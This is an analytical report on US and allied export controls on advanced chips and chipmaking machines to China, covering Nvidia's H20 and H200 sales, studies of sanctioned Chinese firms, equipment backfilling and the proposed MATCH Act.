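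The US government began issuing licences in February and had approved ten buyers by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia took a further charge of $0.4 billion for H200 chips and supplies it did not expect to sell. In the quarter to July, its licensed shipments brought in under $0.9 billion, less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia reported that it had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed and attributed the shortfall to Chinese restrictions.

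### Where sales stood in November 2026

Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter, so the Chinese sales were

$2.4 billion ÷ $115.8 billion ≈ 2.1%.

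Total revenue had risen by 103% in a year. That increase, $58.8 billion, was more than 24 times the licensed Chinese sales.

On November 17, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That 3% margin is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia had just earned from licensed sales to China.

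The halt matters more than the forecast. Nvidia's previous outlook had also assumed no such revenue from China, but the company then brought in $2.4 billion, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026).

Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. She had replaced Jensen Huang, who resigned the week before and had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200. The board has since set up a standing committee on national security and export controls, to which Nvidia's trade compliance staff report directly. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), the Chinese business publication Caixin judged the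 new management clearly more cautious about China. Nvidia's caution may therefore have contributed to the halt, along with the policies of the two governments.

Nvidia could easily afford the loss. Its quarterly research spending rose by 64%, from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending July 2025 to $7.1 billion in the quarter ending July 2026. These accounts show no sign of the "death spiral" that critics fear for American chip companies.

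Nvidia may still have given up a lot of revenue. If China had kept its 19% share of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, customers there would have spent about $47 billion instead of $19.7 billion. That $27 billion gap is probably too high an estimate of the loss, because it assumes that Chinese demand would have grown as fast as demand elsewhere and that Nvidia could have had the extra chips made while TSMC's packaging lines were full.

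### Washington's limits and Beijing's

The cause of the lost sales differs from chip to chip.

| Chip | US policy | Chinese policy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Licence required from August 2022 | No comparable limit at the time | Washington |
| A800, H800 | Licence required from October 2023 | No comparable limit at the time | Washington |
| H20 | Licence required from April 2025, granted from August 2025 | Purchases restricted once licences came | Washington, then Beijing |
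| H200 | Licences granted from February 2026 | Small quantities allowed | Beijing, until Nvidia's own halt |
| Blackwell generation | Still under export controls | Untested | Washington |

Washington is thus responsible for the $4.5 billion charge. Beijing is mostly responsible for Nvidia's failure to sell many H20s after August 2025 and for the shortfall in H200 sales up to October 2026. But Beijing wants to rely less on American technology partly because Washington has shown that it can cut off the supply. Having seen Washington ban the H20 and then allow it within a few months, Beijing also has reason to doubt that H200 sales would last.

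A stockpile of chips in Hong Kong is evidence of Beijing's role. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 of the chips in the preceding months.

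The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at a low price of $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in Nvidia's best quarter. Nvidia had also described its licences as covering "small amounts". Chips stored in Hong Kong need a licence too, because US controls treat it as part of China. Nvidia may still own some of the stock and not yet have recorded a sale, or intermediaries may have obtained chips in other ways. The reported deliveries are easier to reconcile with the accounts, since eight companies buying 10,000 chips each at $30,000 a chip would account for the whole $2.4 billion. The story is therefore better evidence that Beijing was holding back imports than of the exact number of chips waiting.

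Chinese companies still wanted more of the chips than they could get, because the US and Chinese governments were both restricting supply. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot legally sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

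### Whether looser US rules would win the market back

Washington has loosened its rules twice, but its permission alone has not restored Nvidia's sales to China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in part of one quarter before the controls tightened in April 2025. The later H20 licences had brought in about $50 million by late October 2025, and the H200 licences brought in no more than a few billion dollars by October 2026.

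It is less clear what would have happened under more generous terms. Buyers needed individual approval, the quantities were small, and the H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's best. Beijing might have found it harder to refuse Blackwell chips, which are much further ahead of Chinese products than the H200 is. But a better American chip would also be a greater threat to the domestic industry Beijing wants to protect.

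AsiaOne cites a July report by The Information, a technology publication, that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited quantities of Nvidia's H200 for training AI models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the running of finished models. Beijing was letting in American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst and reserving the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. If it kept to this policy, looser American rules would help Chinese developers train models without taking much business from Huawei.

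Nvidia can still sell some products in China without a licence. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of one of these, the less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list prices. That is more than Nvidia earned from all its Chinese customers in any of the three years to January 2026. However, these are only orders, and Beijing could restrict the cards as it restricted the H20. If Nvidia delivers most of them, it will still have a business in China despite losing the market there for its better AI chips.

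The H20 and H200 cases show that the controls' effect is hard to reverse, but not whether the original controls were a mistake. Critics can still argue that Beijing would have had less reason to refuse Nvidia's chips if Washington had never restricted them, and that relaxing the rules after three years came too late.

### Nvidia's and Huawei's shares of the market

Estimates of Nvidia's and Huawei's shares of the Chinese market vary widely because they are based on different measures. In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to zero. IDC, a market research company, put Nvidia's share of AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025 at about 55% and Huawei's at about 20%.

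The two estimates can be reconciled because Huang was describing current sales of advanced data-centre chips after Beijing had turned away the H20, while IDC's full-year count includes the H20s that Nvidia sold before April. IDC also counts weak and strong cards equally, so its figures do not show who supplied most of the computing power. Both estimates predate the H200 sales of 2026. In August 2025, Nvidia warned that it might be "effectively" shut out of the Chinese data-centre market, according to Fortune (2025), and a year later it reported that it was.

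### The argument over a Chinese home market

Nvidia argues that leaving China strengthens its competitors everywhere. AI developers write software for particular chips, and most have long used CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. When Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they adapt their programs to Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN platform. Each adapted program makes the Ascend more useful to other customers. Huawei's sales in China then fund better chips, which it can offer abroad with the software already written. In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia told investors that its exclusion from China had already "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems".

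Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument and gave no figures for the effect. There is some evidence that Chinese companies are taking the steps it describes. Tao and Chi report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Huawei moved CANN to open-source development in September 2026, and had tested an Ascend system on a live telecom network with China Mobile's Hubei branch in June. They quote Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom industry expert, who expects Nvidia to face tougher competition in China even if Washington later eases its rules, because more developers will have adapted their software. Xiang also thinks many inference tasks don't need high-end chips, though training the largest models still does. A state newspaper has reasons to present domestic chips as a success, and a test on one network does not show that developers are leaving CUDA in large numbers.

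Supporters of the controls reply that China would replace American chips in any case. Beijing has been aiming for a complete domestic industry since 2014, and it limited purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington would have allowed them. They argue that selling more chips would bring Nvidia a few years of revenue but would not keep Chinese developers on CUDA. Each chip would also add to the computing power available to Chinese companies and perhaps to the army. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would have the same combined TPP as about 4 million H20s.

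The case for the controls is stronger while Chinese manufacturers cannot meet demand at home. Huawei's production capacity is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. As long as Huawei can sell every Ascend chip it makes, an Nvidia chip sold in China adds to the country's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Rising prices for H200 servers suggest that this is still the case.

The software part of Nvidia's argument still holds despite the shortage, because it depends on which chips developers learn to use. A company that can get enough H200s has little reason to spend months adapting its programs to Huawei's Ascend chips, however many Huawei can make. But Beijing's preference for Chinese processors in inference pushes developers to do that work anyway.

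Nvidia's argument becomes stronger if Chinese chip production catches up with demand. An H200 sold in China would then be more likely to replace a Huawei Ascend than to add to the total supply of chips, so the sale would reduce Huawei's revenue and add less to China's computing power. But Beijing would then have even less reason to allow H200 imports.

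## How Chinese firms replace restricted suppliers

A Chinese company that loses an American supplier can replace it in three ways. One is to buy from a supplier in another foreign country, which is called backfilling. For example, a Chinese chip factory that can no longer buy an etching machine from the American company Lam Research may be able to buy one from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

Another way is to buy from a Chinese supplier. Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking machines, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre chips, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an essay by Sujai Shivakumar and two co-authors. (Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a denser, more advanced chip.)

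The third way is to redesign the product or factory to work without the restricted item. SMIC has no EUV lithography machines, so it makes its 7-nanometre chips with older DUV machines, which print the finest layers in several exposures instead of one. This takes longer and ruins more chips.

Companies often combine these methods, and some start before any control applies to them. In 2019, when no significant US control applied to it, the Chinese memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its production. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, and the company formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen. Such early replacement makes the effect of controls hard to measure, because the unlisted firms that researchers use for comparison may be replacing American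 suppliers too.

### Four studies of Chinese firms

Besides American suppliers, Crosignani and colleagues studied the Chinese customers that BIS had listed. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) measures listed firms' finances, and *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) measures their research spending.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule BIS introduced in 2007, which required a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after a review. The paper compares Chinese importers of the 59 controlled categories with Chinese importers of the 18 dropped ones.

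All four studies use some form of difference-in-differences comparison.

| Study | Affected firms | Period | Compared with | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | Up to 92 firms and institutes on US lists | Up to late 2023 | Other Chinese customers of US suppliers | 49–60% more new Chinese suppliers; total number of suppliers unchanged |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | 2000–2013 | Importers of goods dropped from the draft rule | Research spending up 49.1%; patent applications up 41.3% |
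| Albertson and colleagues | 149 firms on the Entity List | 2012–2024 | Unlisted firms in the same industries | Revenue down 58%; employment down 33%; assets down 36% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen whose business group is on the Entity List | 2015–2022 | Similar traded companies | No significant change in research spending; subsidies up about 23% |

The first and third results can both be true, even though firms that replaced their suppliers might be expected to keep their sales. Crosignani and colleagues counted suppliers, not the value or quality of what they delivered, so a listed firm that replaces an American chip designer with a Chinese valve maker still has the same number of suppliers. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the listed firms' products may have got worse without American parts, that customers may have avoided them as risky, or that the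 firms could no longer fill their orders. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

The sample behind the 58% fall in revenue is also limited. Before listing, the average firm in it had about 640 employees and 700 million yuan of revenue, making it far smaller than Huawei or SMIC. Because the data end in 2024 and firms needed at least three years of data after listing to be included, the study leaves out the nearly 500 Chinese organisations that BIS added in 2023 and 2024. It also leaves out firms that closed soon after listing, which would make the average harm look smaller than it was.

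Albertson and colleagues may also overstate the harm because a listed company's owner can move business to a related company that BIS has not listed, which their study would record as a loss. Hayakawa and Yang avoid part of this problem by treating every exchange-traded company in a listed group as sanctioned. They found no significant change in income and a fall in assets of only about 6%, which disappeared when they used another statistical method. However, some companies in their sample were not restricted themselves, which would dilute the effect. They also followed firms for only a year after the year of listing, while Albertson and colleagues followed some for five. The shorter period cannot fully explain the different results, because Albertson and colleagues found a 35% fall in revenue in the first year alone. Albertson and colleagues' estimates are best read as the effect on the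 named company, which may be much larger than the effect on the business group that owns it.

### Research spending and patents

The two studies of research spending cover different decades and different kinds of control. The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, and the researchers could follow importers for six years afterwards. The companies Hayakawa and Yang studied faced restrictions that named them, and two years may be too short for a new research programme to show up in their accounts.

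The 49.1% increase in research spending is also less certain than it looks. It was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched each affected importer with a similar unaffected one, although the increase in patent applications still was. The two studies may therefore not disagree much about spending.

Some earlier studies of the Entity List found that companies' research spending increased relative to their assets. Hayakawa and Yang point out that this ratio can rise without any extra research. If a company spends 10 million yuan on research and has assets of 100 million, the ratio is 10%. If its assets then fall by 6% and its research spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 10.6%.

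The average does not rule out a strong response at individual companies. Huawei, whose shares are not traded on an exchange, raised its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. The average also does not show what companies would have spent without subsidies. The extra subsidies went mainly to companies for which BIS normally refuses licences, and may have paid for research that lost profits would otherwise have funded. Companies under the milder case-by-case policy built up their inventories instead.

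Patents are only a rough measure of whether a company has replaced a foreign product. A patent shows that someone has described a new technical solution, but not that a machine built on it works reliably in a factory or that anyone wants to buy it. The study of the 2007 rule also counts utility patents, a less demanding category in China. However, the number of inventions that were later granted a patent increased too, which the study used as a check that firms were not simply copying foreign patents.

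Hayakawa and Yang mention a boom in Chinese patenting between 2007 and 2011, when electronics firms were especially likely to file patents for strategic reasons. Electrical machinery was the largest group of controlled goods, so part of the 41.3% increase could also reflect that boom. The study controls for each firm's earlier patenting, but this would remove only some of the boom's effect.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their related patent applications by 361%, but only from about 0.02 to 0.09 per firm per year. The study identified these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so it would miss firms that had tried to make the controlled goods and failed by then.

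### Whether other countries took over the sales

The firm studies' findings on foreign suppliers also differ. Crosignani and colleagues found that companies in US-allied countries that supplied listed Chinese firms had 14% to 17% more revenue after the listing than similar companies. Across all countries outside the US, the estimated increase was only 3% to 5% and statistically weak. These figures cover a supplier's sales to all its customers, so they do not show that the extra revenue came from China.

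After the 2007 rule, by contrast, Chinese firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries together fell by 55.4%, so other countries did not make up for the lost American exports. One reason may be that BIS's review considered whether China could get a product elsewhere, so the products it kept on the list were probably harder than average to replace.

Two studies use trade data to test the recent controls more directly, but their results for chipmaking machines conflict. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products elsewhere, and with exports to China of chip-industry products that the US had not controlled. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024), written at the Institute of Developing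 Economies in Japan, uses monthly trade data for 36 exporting countries.

| Exports to China | Bonnet and colleagues, January 2017 to August 2024 | Hayakawa, January 2018 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | Down 21% | Processors down |
| American machines | No significant change | Down |
| European machines | EU up 139% | Netherlands down |
| Japanese machines | Up 65% | No significant change |

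The findings on Dutch and Japanese machines probably conflict largely because the studies cover different periods. Bonnet and colleagues found that other countries' exports took about eight months to increase. For the October 2022 rules, that means June 2023, only a few months before Hayakawa's data end. Hayakawa's figures show Dutch exports rising sharply from May 2023. The studies also cover different products, since Hayakawa used one customs category of chipmaking machines and Bonnet and colleagues used 17.

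Over the longer period, other countries' exports of machines to China were 66.2% higher, or about $11.5 billion a year, than they would have been without the US controls, according to Bonnet and colleagues. This is the best evidence that foreign companies gained from the restrictions, but not all of the increase replaced American sales.

Sales by the Dutch company ASML are poor evidence that foreign suppliers are replacing American ones in China, although Crosignani and colleagues cite them as an example of China getting round US controls. Much of the Dutch trade is in lithography machines, which no American company makes and which cannot do the job of an American etching machine. Japanese exports are better evidence, because Japanese companies compete with American ones in etching and in depositing thin films.

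Chinese factories were also stockpiling. Their total imports of machines nearly doubled in December 2023 compared with a year earlier, whereas switching suppliers alone would have left the total about the same. Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers bought early because they expected further US controls, and reports that by the summer of 2024 executives at foreign toolmakers were describing unused machines and stocks of parts. If so, these sales were brought forward from later years and may not last.

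Exports from Singapore are even harder to interpret, because American companies make machines there. Some of what looks like backfilling in customs data is therefore American companies shipping from factories abroad. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, attributes the growth in South-East Asian shipments mainly to new American-owned capacity, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. In 2025 China imported $2 billion of machines directly from the United States, compared with $5.7 billion from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*.

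The controls encouraged this shift. In 2020 the chief executive of the American toolmaker KLA told analysts that a new rule would affect machines made in California, but the company also had plants in Israel and Singapore. According to Allen's CSIS paper, the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times US machine exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Chinese customers have also asked American and other foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the US and to remove American citizens from their supply chains. The US can therefore lose factory jobs even when an American company keeps the sale.

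In their CSIS debate with Macchiavelli, Girishankar and Borman wanted controls to block non-American sources too. But Bonnet and colleagues estimate that other countries' machine exports rose most, by 74.2%, after the US rules of November 2023, even though Japan and the Netherlands had introduced their own controls by then. Those controls covered only selected machines, so exports of other machines could still grow.

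### American and Chinese toolmakers

American chip toolmakers' sales in China grew for years despite the controls. Allen found that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures were estimates. This trend ended in the companies' 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

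| Company | Chinese revenue, fiscal 2025 | Share of total revenue | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $8.53 billion | 30% | 37% |
| Lam Research | $6.21 billion | 34% | 42% |
| KLA | $4.01 billion | 33% | 43% |

The three companies still earned nearly $19 billion in China. China's share of their sales fell partly because AI demand raised sales elsewhere, and partly because US rules shut them out of more of the Chinese market. Applied Materials' finance chief estimated that the rules closed off about 10% of that market in fiscal 2024 and more than double that in fiscal 2025. This decline therefore does not measure how many Chinese factories chose to drop American machines.

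CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that Chinese chipmakers are designing out American machines because they no longer trust American companies to keep supplying them. Toolmakers told CSIS that this had made their Chinese sales grow much less than they otherwise would have. They have an interest in saying so because they want looser rules, but the YMTC campaign shows that some chipmakers are designing out American machines.

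Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly from a low base. Naura rose from eighth in the world by sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, according to a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited by the market research company TrendForce (2026). AMEC, which makes etching machines, came thirteenth, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Former Lam and Applied Materials engineers founded AMEC, and chipmakers reportedly use its machines on 5-nanometre production lines.

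Chinese companies' share of the world market is still small. Allen put it at 3.2% in 2023. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) gives 1.2% for 2021 and 6.5% for 2025, but these figures are useful only for showing that the share rose, because they are based on a world market of $41.4 billion, while the three American companies alone had sales of about $59 billion.

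Estimates of their share at home vary more.

- For 2023, Allen's figure is 9.6% of the machines bought by customers in China, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%.
- For 2025, TrendForce reports 20% to 30%, up from about 10% three years earlier.
- Shivakumar and colleagues give 25% for 2024 and 35% for 2025, with 40% in etching and thin-film deposition.

In all the sources, Chinese suppliers' share of the market at least doubled within a few years, though the sources may define the market differently, for example by including or excluding foreign-owned factories in China. Most of the gain was probably in machines for making older types of chips. In lithography, Shanghai Microelectronics admits it is a generation behind ASML.

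Shi told Nikkei that Chinese toolmakers are undercutting each other to win business in factories that foreign companies used to supply, and that their profit margins are falling. That leaves them less money to develop better products, although state funding can make up the difference.

### Whether the controls sped up self-sufficiency

Allen argues that China would have tried to replace American machines even without US restrictions. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A technical roadmap published in 2015 set dated targets, including Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. State funding also began before the October 2022 rules. A national chip investment fund bought into AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

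He also points to solar power. The United States did not restrict exports of the machines that make silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the machines. This shows that China can replace foreign suppliers without being pushed by export controls. Controls may still make a difference in chipmaking, where the machines are much harder to build.

Shivakumar and colleagues think the controls changed how Chinese companies behaved. For decades Beijing had pressed companies that use chips to buy Chinese ones, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave these companies their own reason to switch, since they might lose access to high-end foreign chips. Chinese chipmakers had likewise shown little interest in Chinese chipmaking machines up to 2021. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that the controls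 accelerated the move to Chinese machines.

The market shares mostly support this second view. Chinese toolmakers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the 2022 controls, after about seven years of heavy state support. Their share therefore grew by at most about 2 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2021. It then grew by 5 or 6 points a year up to 2025 according to Shivakumar and colleagues' figures, or by 3 to 7 points according to TrendForce's lower market-share figures.

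Research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers, however, had grown very fast since 2015, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen sees this as evidence that the controls did not cause a boom. But percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. A rise from $100 million to $200 million is 100%, while a rise from $400 million to $600 million is only 50% but adds twice as much money. His data also end in 2024, before the large increase in market share in 2025.

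The faster growth in market share may have other causes. Machines that Chinese companies began developing in 2015 might have become good enough to sell around 2022 in any case. Stockpiling foreign machines in 2023 and 2024 would have lowered the Chinese share in those years and raised it once the buying slowed. When US rules forbid a sale, the Chinese share can also rise simply because an American seller has left.

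Controls can also slow Chinese companies. Since October 2022, Chinese toolmakers have been unable to legally buy many American components or hire American experts. Allen also says earlier controls set back China's phone chip designers and makers of NAND flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers. It seems most likely that the controls sped up purchases of Chinese machines for older chips while making it harder for China to build the most advanced ones.

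China has not met all of its targets. Shivakumar and colleagues write that the 35% share in 2025 beat a target of 30%. But the 30% target in the 2015 roadmap applies to machines for 14- to 20-nanometre chips, while the 35% covers the whole market and probably consists mostly of machines for older processes. China also aimed to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025 but reached about 30%.

### What Chinese plants can now make

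China is strongest in mature chips, which go into cars, appliances and industrial machines, and it now has about half of the world's capacity to make them. Its total chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, according to official figures. Shivakumar and colleagues link this fall to the controls, but the October rules can explain little of it because they were in force for less than three months of that year. World demand for chips had also dropped.

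The same CSIS essay puts the practical limit for Chinese plants at 7 nanometres. The name of a process does not show how many working chips a factory can make with it. If half the chips on a wafer fail, each working chip costs twice as much as it would if all of them worked, and the factory delivers half as many. SMIC's repeated DUV exposures add steps that can go wrong, so its output may be limited even where its technology works. In January 2026, Zhejiang province set a five-year target for designing and making chips and machines at 7 to 3 nanometres, which suggests that officials do not regard these processes as established.

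Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. This would be a major step towards the 2030 target. But a chip factory needs machines that run day and night with very few faults, and a laboratory machine can take years to reach that standard.

The available figures for AI chips measure different things. TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, but their share can grow without much extra production because the US and Chinese governments both limit Nvidia's sales. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E processors, which it compares to Nvidia's H20. If they match the H20's total processing performance, together they equal only about 15,000 H200s on that measure. At least nine Chinese companies have passed 10,000 AI chips, counting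 orders as well as deliveries.

Sales by Chinese designers are also an imperfect measure of production in Chinese plants. Huawei had Ascend chips made at TSMC through intermediaries, so some of its past deliveries are not evidence of what SMIC can make. Huawei's capacity is projected to fall from 5.3% to 2.2% of Nvidia's, but this could happen even if Huawei makes more chips. The ratio would fall by that much if Nvidia's capacity tripled and Huawei's grew by a quarter. Any such estimate depends on how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer, which outsiders have to guess.

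The supply of high-bandwidth memory may limit Chinese production of AI chips as much as the supply of processors does. In 2025 Beijing reportedly asked for looser controls on this memory, which suggests that Chinese factories could not make enough of it at the time. Chinese plants that learned to make more processors would still need the memory to finish the AI chips.

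## The dispute with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with immersion DUV lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan produce. No American company sells them, so the US cannot stop the supply by restricting its own exporters and has instead pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict theirs. In December 2026 congressional negotiators put a bill into the annual defence act that would apply US law to companies in both countries if their governments did not match American limits.

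### Why US limits fail without the two countries

A chip factory needs every type of machine on its production line, and American companies lead in only some of them. When the United States alone restricts sales to China, much of the lost business can move to companies such as Tokyo Electron. If the American, Dutch and Japanese governments all block sales, a Chinese factory is left with Chinese machines and whatever it has stockpiled.

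In 2019, under heavy US pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers then turned to DUV machines, which were still legal, and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese plants. SMIC has used DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

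Washington has some direct power over ASML because the company's machines contain American parts, including light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. US law normally covers a foreign machine bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, but BIS can lower that threshold to zero for particular goods.

### How Washington won their consent

BIS restricted sales of American machines to advanced Chinese plants in October 2022, before it had any agreement with the Netherlands or Japan. American toolmakers lost business at once, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could go on selling. Talks in Washington ended in late January 2023 with an understanding that none of the three governments published. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, nine months after the American restrictions, and the Netherlands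 began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines in September, almost eleven months after the American restrictions.

Both governments presented the rules as their own security policy, and neither rule singled out China. The governments had their own reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, but they also knew that Washington could extend its jurisdiction to their companies if they refused. Since the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

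In October 2023 BIS went further and used the zero threshold to claim control over two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese plants. The Netherlands tightened its own rules in September 2024 to require a licence for both models. This returned the licensing decision to the Dutch government, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington.

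During 2024 American officials also pressed both countries to stop their companies from servicing machines already in China. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more machines that December, it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and several other countries. In April 2025 the Dutch government added more measuring and inspection equipment to its list of controlled exports. Under the bargain that had emerged by then, American controls did not apply to partners that kept adequate controls of their own.

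### What Dutch, EU and Japanese law allows

The Dutch government would have trouble copying the American rules in full. Trade policy belongs to the EU, and a member state can restrict exports only in ways EU law permits. The main law is the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which lists goods with both civilian and military uses by their technical properties and requires a licence to export them from the EU. Most entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees its lists by consensus. New entries are hard to agree because Russia is a member.

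Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control exports of additional goods for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands used this power in 2023. The Dutch rule applies to machines that meet a technical description. For lithography machines, the description covers how finely the machine prints and how accurately it lines up one layer with the next. Exporters need a licence only for machines that meet the description, but officials can refuse one because they distrust the buyer.

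The regulation has no equivalent of the Entity List. A government can require a licence for an unlisted product if it may be used in weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. Equipment for a plant that makes chips for phones or cars would not normally meet that test, even if the same company made AI chips elsewhere. The EU can name companies in its sanctions, but only if all 27 member governments agree.

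A ban on repairs would also be difficult. EU law treats repair and maintenance as "technical assistance", which generally needs a licence only when it has a link to weapons or military use. The Dutch government can withhold listed parts and software, and ASML's engineers could not do much without them, but this does not give it a general power to forbid engineers from adjusting machines in China.

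Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act works in much the same way. The government lists controlled goods and technology. Exporters need individual approval to send the 23 types of equipment to China, while sales to 42 friendly countries and regions go through a simpler procedure. The trade ministry also publishes a list of foreign organisations that concern it because of weapons programmes, but making advanced chips commercially is not in itself a ground for inclusion. The law can cover instruction and training that pass on listed technology, but it does not cover every repair.

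These limits come from existing law, which the Dutch and Japanese parliaments or the EU could change. But that would take longer than it takes a ministry to add a machine to a list, which matters because the bill's deadline is measured in days.

### The machines and plants in the MATCH Act

Two versions of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act reached Congress in April 2026. The House version is dated April 2 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026), and the Senate version is dated April 13 (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House bill on April 22 (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered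 a milder text for that meeting (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

All the versions combine a ban on certain machines throughout China with a ban on nearly all supplies to certain plants.

The machine ban covers equipment that no "country of concern", a group that includes China and Russia, makes in quantity at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The Senate bill defines both conditions. The quantity has to meet 75% of demand from those countries, and the quality has to be good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to buy the machine. Both original bills also list equipment that the ban must cover in any case:

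- all immersion DUV lithography machines
- tools that etch and fill the vertical connections through stacked chips, which high-bandwidth memory needs
- etching machines that work at very low temperatures
- machines that deposit cobalt

The House bill adds that these count "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up a chip's layers. The Dutch rules use it to separate ASML's better models from its lesser ones, a distinction that would disappear under the bill.

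The general test may cover more than the list does. China's only notable lithography company, Shanghai Microelectronics, is far behind ASML, so US officials could well decide that no Chinese company matches even ASML's older, non-immersion machines.

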